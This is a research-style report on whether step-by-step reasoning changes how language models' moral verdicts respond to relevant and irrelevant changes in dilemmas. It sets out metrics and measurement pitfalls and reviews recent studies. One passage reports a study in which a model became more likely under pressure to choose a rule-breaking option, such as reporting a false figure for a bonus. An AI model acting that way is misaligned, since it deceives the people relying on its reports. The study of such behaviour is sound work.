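# How step-by-step reasoning affects language models' sensitivity to moral features

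## What does it mean to be sensitive to a moral feature, and why might reasoning change it?

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) defines moral sensitivity as identifying the morally relevant features of a situation and using them as the basis for action. Researchers often test it by changing one detail of a dilemma and checking whether the answer changes. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can answer a moral question at once or write out some reasoning first, and researchers want to know whether the reasoning makes the answer depend more closely on the facts that matter.

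In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the bystander may pull the lever, and the model answers yes, giving the reason that fewer people should die. The yes is the model's *verdict*, and the reason it gives is its *cited principle*. The researcher then writes two more versions. One puts a single worker on the main track and five on the siding. The other keeps the original numbers and adds that it is raining.

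Both rewrites are *perturbations*, which are controlled changes to a dilemma or to how it is asked about. The number of workers on each track is a *relevant feature* under the principle that fewer people should die, so reversing the numbers should change the verdict from yes to no. The rain is an *irrelevant feature* and should not change the verdict, unless the story allows it to hide the workers or weaken the brakes.

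A perturbation can also change only the question and leave the story as it is. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the lever case to OpenAI's GPT-4o in several wordings. When the question was "Should I pull the lever?", the model mostly refused or gave no clear answer. When it was "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", the model almost always answered yes. A *framing effect* is a change of verdict that comes from the description or the question while the morally important facts stay the same. A strict reader could dispute this example by denying that the two questions are the same, since an act can be permissible without being what a person should do.

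### Relevant by whose standard?

Suppose the model had answered no in the original case, because nobody may kill an innocent person to save others. The number of workers would then be irrelevant, and a model that applied this principle consistently would answer no in all three versions. Philosophers call the first principle consequentialist (its best-known form is utilitarianism) and the second deontological, and they have not agreed on which kind is right. We can test sensitivity without settling that disagreement. Throughout this report, a feature counts as relevant if the principle the model cites makes it relevant, and the test is whether the model's verdicts change with those features and no others.

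Kilov and colleagues use a related method that also doesn't require a correct moral theory. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and added material meant to be irrelevant: emotional anecdotes, superfluous details or unrelated chat histories. They then compared the moral features that a model listed before and after the additions. If the morally relevant structure is the same, the lists should be much the same, whatever the right answer to the case is. But this covers only half of their definition, because a model could list the number of workers every time and still give a verdict that does not depend on it.

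Testing a model against its own principle has drawbacks too. A model that applied a repugnant principle with perfect consistency would pass the test. A vague principle, such as "weigh all the harms carefully", fits either verdict and so tests nothing. A model's answer could also appeal to saving lives in one version of a case and to the ban on killing in the next. Each answer would agree with the reason given for it, but the model would not have followed one principle across both versions. A useful test therefore needs a principle definite enough to rule out some verdicts, and it must apply that same principle to every version.

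### From prompt to verdict

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In a *direct answer*, the model gives its verdict immediately after the prompt. In a *chain of thought*, it writes out reasoning before the verdict, usually because the prompt asks for it. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) traces the technique to work from 2022, which showed that an instruction as simple as "Let's think step by step" could get a model to write out the intermediate steps.

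The early gains from chain-of-thought prompting were in arithmetic, and they varied between problem sets. Plaat and colleagues collect figures showing that it raised the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from 15.6% to 46.9% on one set of school mathematics problems, but only from 70.3% to 71.3% on another. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Some models have a *thinking mode*, a setting that turns this reasoning on or off.

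Written reasoning can affect the verdict because it becomes part of the text from which the model computes the verdict. Let *x* be the prompt, *r* the reasoning and *v* the verdict. A direct answer comes from the probability P(*v* | *x*), the chance of that verdict given the prompt alone. With a chain of thought, the chance of a verdict is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

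P(*v* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) · P(*v* | *x*, *r*), summed over every possible *r*.

The left side now refers to a prompt that lets the model reason first, so it need not match the direct answer. The formula also shows two ways the rain could affect the verdict. It can change what the model writes (the first factor), or it can affect the verdict directly, because the model still has the prompt in its context when it gives the verdict (the second). The rain's influence might weaken if the reasoning ignores it and dwells on the number of workers, or strengthen if the reasoning treats the rain as important. If the second factor is the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning has no effect on the verdict.

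There is some evidence that the reasoning has an effect. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports an experiment with nine models that kept the story in one language and switched only the language of the model's reasoning, between English and Chinese. Between 12% and 32% of verdicts changed on one set of moral cases, depending on the model, and between 8% and 24% on the other. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed anyway, because a model can give different verdicts when a researcher repeats an identical prompt. The share that changes under repetition is the *noise floor*, and only changes beyond it count as an effect of the language.

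### Three hypotheses

Reasoning might change a model's sensitivity to a moral feature by tying its verdicts to principles. If a model responding to a trolley problem writes that fewer people should die and then counts the workers on each track, it can use both premises to reach its conclusion. A model that answers directly has no room to write out the count and may repeat the usual answer to the puzzle.

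Reasoning might instead work as a filter. As the model works out which details are relevant, it may leave out the rain, or mention it and set it aside. If the verdict depends on the written reasoning, it would then depend less on the rain. This could happen even in a model that applies its principles badly.

The sceptical hypothesis is that the prompt already settles the verdict, and the chain of thought only supplies reasons that fit it. Those reasons would be a *post-hoc justification*, even though they appear before the verdict in the text.

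For a model that cites the principle that fewer people should die, the hypotheses predict different things when the researcher moves from direct answers to reasoning:

| Hypothesis | Numbers reversed | Rain added | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ties verdicts to principles | The verdict turns to no more reliably | No prediction | They agree with the verdict more often |
| Reasoning filters out irrelevant influences | No prediction | The verdict changes less often | They omit the rain or dismiss it |
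| Reasoning only elaborates the justification | The verdict changes as often as before | The verdict changes as often as before | They grow longer and fit whatever the verdict is |

A researcher needs to test both morally irrelevant and morally relevant changes to tell genuine reasoning from a default answer. A model that answers yes to every trolley question will correctly give the same answer if it is raining, but it will also answer yes when pulling the lever kills five people to save one. Himmelreich also distinguishes genuine reasoning from a default, which does not respond to the features of the case. The next section covers how to turn the comparison into a rate and allow for the noise floor.

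Each hypothesis can be partly true. Reasoning might stop the weather from influencing a model's verdict without changing how the model responds to the numbers, or it might change the verdict in close cases and only add a justification in easy ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports a mixed result. In cases with a fairly clear answer, turning reasoning on reduced the influence of irrelevant material but did not remove it. The researchers also read the reasoning and found that models still connected the distracting material to the dilemma.

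In such tests, a model's explanation after its verdict cannot replace its chain of thought. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, used more than 600 trolley problems and found that chains of thought tended to emphasise duties, while explanations given after the verdict tended to emphasise consequences. Researchers would still need to alter the chain of thought to test whether it produces the verdict.

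### Greene and Haidt

Psychologists proposed related ideas earlier about human moral judgment. Rationalists such as Lawrence Kohlberg held that people reach moral judgments by deliberate reasoning. Intuitionists hold that the judgment comes before the reasoning and is closer to a feeling. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents dual-process theory as a combination of the two traditions.

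The psychologist Joshua Greene developed that theory to explain a puzzle about trolley cases. Most people approve of pulling the lever but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although both actions kill one person and save five. Greene (2009) argues in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that something about the push triggers an automatic emotional response, which usually overrides controlled reasoning in favour of saving more lives. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), he compared the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is slower but can handle unfamiliar conditions.

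Applied to perturbed scenarios, Greene's theory implies that deliberation should give more weight to the number of lives and less to the manner of killing. The hypothesis that reasoning ties verdicts to principles is broader. If a model's principle forbids killing, and reasoning makes the model more opposed to pushing the man off the footbridge, that would support the hypothesis about principles but count against simply applying Greene's theory to models.

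Some of the early evidence for the theory did not hold up. Greene's group first reported that people took longer to approve of harmful acts like the push than to condemn them. A reanalysis showed that this difference came from dilemmas in which the harm had no good rationale, which people condemned quickly. Greene accepted the correction and pointed instead to a later experiment in which a distracting mental task slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones. By 2023, in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, he had also accepted that dilemmas like the push do not set a fast process against a slow one, though he maintained that studies of brain damage still point to distinct emotional and rational responses.

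Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that researchers classify the choice to save more people as utilitarian reasoning and then treat the choice as evidence of such reasoning, when it could equally come from some other process or from a mistake. The objection applies fully to language models, because a model's yes to the lever question does not show which principle, if any, produced it.

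The sceptical hypothesis derives from Jonathan Haidt's account of moral judgment. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, without harm. Most people condemn the act immediately and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, try another reason, and often end by saying that they just know it is wrong. Haidt concludes that people usually reason about morality more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth.

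But he allows that private reasoning can sometimes override a person's first reaction, mainly when that reaction is weak, and that imagining another person's position can trigger a new intuition that conflicts with the first. He also offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

Moral dumbfounding occurs when people refuse to drop a moral verdict even though they can't give reasons for it. For almost two decades, the evidence for it came from one unpublished study of 30 people, as McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Just wrong?*. Later studies have reproduced it, though it may be less common than psychologists once assumed. Some critics argue that the participants did have reasons, such as a belief that harm was likely, but failed to state them.

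### Why the human accounts may not transfer

Both accounts describe two kinds of process in a person. A language model uses the same network and the same next-token prediction for a direct answer and for a chain of thought, so it has no obvious pair of systems in which one could override the other. In his table contrasting intuition and reasoning, Haidt lists intuition as dependent on the brain and body that house it, and reasoning as something any rule-following machine could carry out. A chatbot's written reasoning steps are also predictions of likely text, so we can't conclude from this contrast that it has only the reasoning half. Researchers borrow the labels "System 1" and "System 2", the usual names for fast and slow thinking, but Plaat and colleagues explain that in this field the labels are often shorthand for single-step and multi-step tasks.

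Haidt attributes lawyerly reasoning to the wish to agree with friends and the need to protect one's self-image. These causes do not easily apply to models either. A model might produce lawyerly text because of how it was trained. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes how developers train models first to predict text and then, with human feedback, to produce text that mimics human moral rationalization. It explicitly claims no structural analogy between human moral cognition and activity inside a model.

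Still, the resemblance may come partly from the training text. People wrote that text, and *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the mechanisms Haidt and Greene describe influenced what they wrote. A model could have learned to give a verdict first and reasons second, or to revise a first reaction, without having anything like an emotion. The human theories are therefore a fair source of hypotheses about models, but testing those hypotheses requires evidence from the models themselves.

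The quality of the written reasons can't settle the matter either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' moral explanations on Kohlberg's scale and found that nearly all the models wrote at its highest stages, which appeal to abstract principles, whereas most human adults reason a stage lower, in terms of law and social order. Language models evidently produce principled language easily. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave three models the same dilemmas in six languages, asking each time for a verdict and the considerations that mattered most. The considerations scored high on a Kohlberg-style scale in both English and Russian, but the verdicts in those two languages differed significantly.

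## How can the effect of reasoning be measured?

To measure the effect of reasoning, a researcher needs two conditions that differ in the reasoning and as little else as possible. The researcher gives the model the same perturbed cases in both conditions and compares how the verdicts change. The comparison can mislead if other things vary along with the reasoning, and the conclusion can depend on how the researcher counts the verdicts.

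### Four ways to vary the reasoning

The most direct design switches thinking mode off and on in a single model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with five models and 100 scenarios, changing only the reasoning setting. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same, so differences in training can't explain a change of verdict. The lowest setting on Google's Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, so for that model Madur compared "minimal" thinking with "low" thinking. Comparisons between models are weaker still, because some use far more thinking tokens than others. The models also ran at different temperatures (the setting for how randomly the software picks each token), which affects the noise floor.

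*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) applies the same design to seven models in healthcare decisions, with ten sessions per condition. Each session keeps earlier questions and answers in the conversation, as a human participant would remember them. The answer to the first question can therefore influence all the later answers, so the independent observations are the sessions rather than the individual answers.

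A researcher can also keep the model the same and vary whether the prompt asks for reasons before the verdict or for the verdict first. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tried both prompts with four ordinary models on everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The verdict differed between the two prompts in 22.8% of comparisons. Moving the original instructions, unchanged, into the system prompt (a separate field for standing instructions) changed 22.5% of verdicts, although it added no reasoning. Any change of prompt may shift verdicts, so attributing the difference to reasoning requires a control prompt that is changed just as much but doesn't ask for moral reasoning.

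In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) controlled for the amount of text the model writes before choosing. One prompt asked the model to think about what was at stake, and another asked it to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. Both had a limit of 512 tokens. If reasoning helped only because the model wrote more text first, the restatement should have helped as much. A third prompt added one sentence at the start of the restatement, naming the moral norm at stake. In OLMo-3, a small open model, that sentence alone produced about a third of the effect of reasoning, though the estimate ranged from 18% to 64%.

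Reasoning models are easy to compare with ordinary ones, but the results are hard to interpret. Himmelreich compared OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the two pairs differ in much more than reasoning. On one wording of the lever question, GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 100% of the time. Neither is a reasoning model, so a gap of 86 points can arise without any difference in reasoning. Comparing models trained from the same base model doesn't solve this problem. Reblitz-Richardson tested two assistants that Meta and the research institute Ai2 had trained from the same Llama 3.1 weights. Across the whole set of scenarios, only Meta's became measurably more likely to act against its own moral judgment under pressure.

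The last design varies how much reasoning effort is requested from one model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that models often ignore the request. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and a setting that allowed it about 8,000 tokens produced a median of seven tokens. Someone who looked only at the settings might conclude that reasoning makes no difference, when the model had hardly reasoned. Testing only two effort levels could also miss how the effect changes. GPT-5.4-mini's bias towards one answer word, for example, rose and then fell as effort increased.

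Comparing verdicts by the length or style of the reasoning, rather than by the reasoning setting, can mislead because models tend to reason more about difficult cases. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva read the reasoning of three models, they found that the models tended to recheck their conclusions in the same scenarios. Where rechecking appeared under all three prompts they compared, the verdicts agreed across prompts 37.9% of the time, against 76.2% where it never appeared. Rechecking may have made the verdicts less stable, but it is at least as likely that hard cases caused both the rechecking and the disagreement. Setting a strict token limit avoids this problem but can cut the reasoning short. OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within 512 tokens in only 8% of runs, so most of its verdicts came from incomplete reasoning.

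### Counting flips

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two versions. Let R be the flip rate after a relevant change, I the flip rate after an irrelevant change, and N the noise floor. The researcher has to measure all three in both conditions, since reasoning might also alter the noise.

A model that is sensitive to the right things should have a high R and a low I. *Selectivity* is the difference between them:

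S = R − I.

The noise floor drops out of this formula, because (R − N) − (I − N) is also R − I. The effect of reasoning is then the change in selectivity:

E = S(with reasoning) − S(direct answers).

Here is an invented example with 100 cases:

| | Direct answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flips after a relevant change (R) | 40 | 30 |
| Flips after an irrelevant change (I) | 20 | 10 |
| Flips when the prompt is simply repeated (N) | 10 | 5 |
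| Selectivity, R − I | 20 points | 20 points |
| Noise-corrected ratio, (R − N) / (I − N) | 3 | 5 |

Reasoning left selectivity unchanged but clearly improved the ratio, since the model now responds five times as often to relevant changes as to irrelevant ones, up from three. Reasoning removed ten relevant flips and ten irrelevant ones, which selectivity weights equally, so they cancel out. The ratio rose despite the loss of relevant flips, and that loss matters if those ten verdicts ought to have changed.

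Subtracting the noise floor is only an approximation, because a random flip can cancel a real one. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and noise is equally common in every case. If a change really alters the verdict in a share *t* of cases, the observed flip rate is *t*(1 − N) + (1 − *t*)N, which gives *t* = (R − N) / (1 − 2N) for relevant changes. For direct answers, the corrected rates are 37.5% and 12.5%. With reasoning, they are about 27.8% and 5.6%. The ratio is still 3 for direct answers and 5 with reasoning, but the difference falls from 25 points to about 22. Depending on the measure, the same invented counts can therefore show no effect, an improvement or a slight decline.

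The ratio is also unstable. It would have been 11 if there had been eight repeat flips under reasoning instead of five. It would be meaningless for van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, where small edits such as a remark about the weather flipped 7.5% of verdicts and the noise floor averaged 8.3%. That floor is probably too high for the comparison, because they counted a case as noisy if any of three repeats disagreed, but counted a flip when a single new verdict differed from the majority of the three. A single repeat would disagree with that majority less often, so some of the 7.5% may be a real effect.

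Reblitz-Richardson's results show the same ambiguity in a real experiment. Some scenarios put the model under pressure to break a rule, for instance with a bonus for reporting a false figure, and each had a matching version without the pressure. In Meta's Llama 3.1 model, reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the rule-breaking option by 0.35 with pressure and by 0.21 without it, relative to the restatement. Measured by subtraction, reasoning weakened the influence of the pressure. But the proportional cut was nearly the same, since reasoning left 30% of the original probability with pressure and 32% without it. Measured by proportion, reasoning made rule-breaking less likely in both versions but did not specifically weaken the influence of the pressure. Reblitz-Richardson added the proportional analysis after seeing the results and labelled it as such.

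### When a lower flip rate is misleading

R, I and N are all zero for a model that always answers yes. A fall in I is therefore an improvement only if R does not also fall.

A model can also flip less because it has become more decisive. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that a model endorses an action under two opposite ways of putting the question:

p± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*).

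Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term θ is the model's leaning on the case, from −1 to 1, and *m* is how far the wording pushes it. The term *s* sets how gradually the model switches from no to yes, so a decisive model has a small *s*.

With invented values of θ = 0.3, *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, the two wordings give probabilities of about 88% and 73%, a gap of 15 points. If *s* falls to 0.05, the gap shrinks to 2 points, although *m* is unchanged. When the model has no leaning (θ = 0), the same fall in *s* widens the gap from 24 points to 76. A study would therefore report that the model had become more robust if it used easy cases, and less robust if it used close ones. This is a realistic concern, because Huang found that *s* halved in one open model when it deliberated. Researchers should report how many of their cases are close for the model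 they are testing.

### Principle tracking

Flip rates don't show whether a verdict moved in the right direction. *Principle tracking* does. It takes the cases in which the model cites a principle, changes the feature that this principle makes relevant, and counts how often the verdict moves as the principle requires:

T = (cases in which the verdict moves as the cited principle requires) / (cases in which the cited principle requires a move).

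If a model cites the principle that fewer people should die, its answer should change from yes to no when the numbers in the lever case are reversed. Answering yes both times fails, and so does switching from no to yes, although that would count as a flip. A model that always says yes scores zero, and one that answers at random scores 25%. To test a ban on killing instead, the researcher could clear the siding so that pulling the lever kills nobody.

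Comparing a model's justification with its choice in a single case is a weaker test. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reports that some models gave justifications from the higher stages of Kohlberg's scale for choices typical of the lower ones, a mismatch it calls moral decoupling. Even a match would not have shown that the stated principle guided the choice, because a model can fit a reason to any single verdict. This is harder when a second version of the case requires the opposite verdict.

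The main difficulty is that reasoning can change which principle a model cites. Madur found that all five models changed the ethical framework they named more often than they changed their verdict. A model could therefore score higher with reasoning only because it switched to principles that are easier to follow. One remedy is to compare only the cases in which the model cites the same principle with and without reasoning, but this discards the rest. Another is to state the principle in the prompt, but that tests whether the model follows an instruction. Madur also warns that two models may both name "utilitarian" as their framework while reasoning quite differently, so a sentence stating the principle is more useful than a label.

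Asking once may not be enough either. When Reblitz-Richardson paraphrased the question of what a person should do, OLMo-3 chose a different option in 30% of scenarios. If the principles a model cites are as unstable, T will be low partly because the researcher is holding the model to a principle it would not have cited if asked again.

### Refusals, answer order, dates and scoring

These measures depend on recording verdicts correctly, and a refusal is not a verdict. If a researcher codes refusals as no, an increase in refusals will look like a moral shift. Reporting only the share of yes answers can mislead in the same way. In Himmelreich's study, GPT-4o seemed reluctant to pull the lever because refusals and unclear answers lowered that share. Excluding refusals can also distort the comparison. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated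 an earlier experiment in which models choose whom a self-driving car should spare. About a fifth of the answers from Meta's Llama 2 did not clearly pick either option, and the researchers excluded them. If different cases are excluded for direct answers than for reasoning, the two conditions no longer cover the same dilemmas. It is safer to report refusals as a separate outcome and to calculate flip rates only on cases that the model answered in every version and both conditions.

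The order and labels of the answers can affect a model's choice as much as the dilemma does. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2's preferences often reversed. They also found that the earlier experiment had distributed characteristics unevenly between the two labels. If younger people appear more often under "Case 1", a model that tends to choose "Case 1" will seem to prefer sparing the young. With balanced data, some models' choices on several characteristics looked random.

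Yes-or-no questions have a similar flaw, since a model might favour the word "no" or whichever option comes last. Huang asked separately whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed the action. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsement, and *p*₂ the probability when "no" means endorsement. Their average estimates the model's view, and *p*₁ − *p*₂ measures the bias from the answer format. A model that always says no has *p*₁ = 0 and *p*₂ = 1, so the average is 50% and the bias is −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 with thinking off, and thinking moved it 0.70 towards zero. In a test that asked each question only one way, this change in bias could be mistaken for a change in moral sensitivity.

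In another test, Huang avoided answer labels by letting models state their decisions in their own words and having other models classify them. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the answers, but the dilemmas offered only two courses of action. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had people check free-form advice against five categories of blame, agreement was 66.1%.

Results can also drift between dates. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same lever prompt on 5 March and 14 March 2026, using the same version of the model, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%. The rates were stable within each session. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model, but did not record the identifier that might have revealed it. Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart and found that 97.5% and 98.8% of answers matched for two Claude models and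 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna, while each model's average leaning barely changed. Drift does not always occur, but if researchers collect direct answers one week and reasoned answers the next, they cannot rule it out as a cause of any difference. Alternating the two conditions within a session would largely remove the problem.

Finally, researchers sometimes score direct and reasoned answers differently. When an open model answers directly in one word, they can read the probability of each option without generating text. After reasoning, they usually sample an answer and record it. Suppose that adding rain lowers the probability of yes from 90% to 60%. Yes is still the most likely answer, so scoring by the most likely answer shows no flip. But if they sampled one answer for each version, the two would differ 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6).

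Reading the probabilities after one chain of thought does not make the two scores equivalent, because it gives the chance of a verdict only for that chain. Estimating the overall chance requires sampling many chains. The gap can be large. When Reblitz-Richardson forced OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to give an option letter without reasoning, the letter matched the model's own sampled answer only 69% of the time, below the study's minimum of 80%. To compare reasoning with restatement, Reblitz-Richardson instead read the probabilities at the same point in both conditions, immediately after the word "Answer:".

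## Does the same model reach different verdicts when it thinks first?

Models usually reach the same verdict whether or not they think first. In spring 2026, Madur gave five models 100 scenarios with thinking off and then on, and each model changed 1% to 9% of its verdicts. The ethical framework each model named as its own changed more often, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. Verdicts changed more in a later experiment, in which models voted on whether to expel a member of a group.

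### Madur's comparison

Madur wrote the scenarios. They include 15 trolley problems, 25 cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and ten contemporary dilemmas such as pandemic triage. The other 50 are perturbations, made up of ten situations in two wordings each and ten more in three versions that vary a person's age, nationality, occupation or a similar trait. No independent panel checked the scenarios, but Madur only compares verdicts with each other, so the results don't depend on any answer being correct.

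Every model filled in the same form in both conditions, giving a verdict, a yes-or-no version of the verdict, a confidence rating, one of six framework labels (utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other), a few sentences of reasons and a one-sentence principle. A model that filled in the form in order therefore gave its verdict before writing its reasons. Madur requested three answers per scenario in each condition, obtained 2,963 usable answers out of 3,000, and took the majority.

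| Model | Mean thinking tokens | Verdicts changed | Labels changed | Consistent paraphrase pairs (of 10), off → on | Inconsistent demographic triplets (of 10), off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 |

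For Gemini, "off" means minimal thinking. Madur intended a light setting for all the models, but the amount of thinking differed between them by a factor of 80. Claude's 33 tokens are about a sentence or two, so its single changed verdict is little evidence of what longer reasoning would do. The two models that thought most also changed the most verdicts, but Gemini used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. Because the five models differ in so many other ways, comparing them can't show whether more thinking causes more changes.

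### How much of this is noise?

When Madur repeated identical requests, the three verdicts differed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting, and the three framework labels differed on 4 to 22.

To estimate roughly how much this could affect the results, suppose that a model is equally likely to give either of two answers on an unstable scenario. Three samples will then disagree 75% of the time, and two independent majority votes will differ 50% of the time. Seven visibly unstable scenarios would produce four or five changed verdicts from noise alone, and 22 visibly unstable labels would produce about 15 changed labels. This is the worst case for a choice between two answers, because a model that leans towards one of them changes its majority less often. On this estimate, the eight or nine changes in DeepSeek and Qwen are probably not all noise. The single changes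 in Claude and Gemini could easily be noise, and so could many of the label changes. Madur gives only the range across models, so we can't compare each model's changes with the number expected from its own noise.

The repeats may also understate the noise for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, which ran at temperature zero, where a repeated prompt should give nearly the same answer. A verdict in a close case can look stable across these repeats and still change after a trivial edit to the prompt. Switching thinking on could change such a verdict in the same way, whatever the reasoning contains.

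### Rewordings and demographic details

With thinking off, all five models already gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs in the paraphrase test, which left almost no room for improvement. Claude and DeepSeek each gave matching verdicts on one fewer pair when they thought first. That drop is too small to show that thinking did any harm, because each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. In an earlier test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that extended thinking barely made verdicts more stable when they changed how they asked the question.

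The demographic results look better for the hypothesis that reasoning filters out irrelevant details. Madur's inconsistency score is the share of triplets in which at least one version gets a different verdict. It fell from 0.30 to 0.10 in DeepSeek and from 0.20 to 0.10 in both GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and it rose in none of the models. But there were only ten triplets, so the difference is two triplets in DeepSeek and one each in GPT-5.5 and Qwen.

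The score also counts every difference between versions as a fault, though some may be justified. In one triplet, a parent steals food from a supermarket. The parent is unemployed with children who have not eaten for two days in the first version, a working-class parent whose pay is late in the second, and a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay in the third. Without thinking, DeepSeek permitted the first two thefts and condemned the third. If the principle is that parents must feed their children, need is relevant, so the verdict arguably changed when it should have. If thinking had made DeepSeek give the same verdict on all three, its score would have improved even though it had become less sensitive to a morally relevant fact. Madur's totals do not show which triplets became consistent.

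The principle DeepSeek cited also changed within that triplet, from the duty to care for one's children in the first two versions to the rule against treating other people merely as a means in the third.

### When the label changes and the verdict stays

Only eight of DeepSeek's verdicts changed, so at least 11 of its 19 label changes left the verdict the same. For the other models, this minimum ranged from five to nine. We would expect this if thinking only elaborates the justification.

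Other explanations fit the pattern equally well. Part of it is noise, and part may come from the form, which offers six labels but only two verdicts, so the label has more ways to change. More importantly, different theories often agree about a case. All five models permitted pulling the lever in the standard trolley problem and called their framework utilitarian. But GPT-5.5 also gave a deontological reason, that the one worker is not used as a means, unlike the victims in some other trolley cases. It could have labelled the same answer deontological without changing its reasoning. A model could even switch theories, work out the case again and reach the same verdict, and its reasoning would still have determined that verdict.

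Cases where the theories conflict would be a better test. In the footbridge case, Claude, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen refused to push the stranger and gave deontological reasons, while Gemini approved and gave utilitarian ones. If a model changed its label to utilitarian in this case but still refused to push, that would make it much more likely that the model had chosen the label to fit the verdict. Even this would not show that its written reasoning had no influence, because the model gives the label separately, after the verdict.

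Madur roughly checked whether the labels describe the reasoning by counting words such as "outcome" and "duty" in the thinking text. The most common type of word matched the label in 90% to 92% of cases for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The figure for Claude is based on only 25 of 286 thinking texts, because the rest contained none of the listed words. The high figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the prompt asks for a framework and a model can use part of its thinking to choose one.

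The labels also did not shift in a common direction. DeepSeek's utilitarian share rose from 43% to 48%, GPT-5.5 used both of the main labels slightly more, and the other three models' labels barely changed. Madur could not distinguish any of these shifts from zero.

### Did thinking bring the models closer together?

With thinking off, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios, among them the footbridge, flag desecration and consensual cannibalism. On these scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed with thinking off, and 6.7 with thinking on. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. A statistical test gave p = 0.026, which Madur notes would not be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

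A bigger problem is that Madur chose the scenarios on which the models disagreed when they answered without thinking. Some will be on the list because one model happened to give a verdict it doesn't usually give, and that model would be likely to agree with the majority in any second test. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, would raise agreement on the 21 scenarios even if thinking did not make the models more likely to agree.

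The same effect works in reverse on the other 79 scenarios. All five models agreed on these at first, so agreement could only fall. It fell on four of them, and a different model gave the dissenting verdict each time.

Combining the two groups removes the selection effect. Thinking added about 27 agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios, and the four new dissents removed 16, so the share of agreeing pairs over all 100 scenarios rose from roughly 90% to 91%. Madur's chance-corrected measure of agreement over the whole set rose from 0.78 to 0.79. A second run with thinking off would show how much of the rise on the disputed scenarios happens without thinking. Closer agreement is not evidence of moral sensitivity, because five models can also agree by ignoring the same relevant fact.

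### Later on-off tests

No one appears to have published a repeat of Madur's full set of tests on newer models. Three studies from August and September 2026 switch thinking on and off within a model, or vary how much it thinks, but they cover narrower questions.

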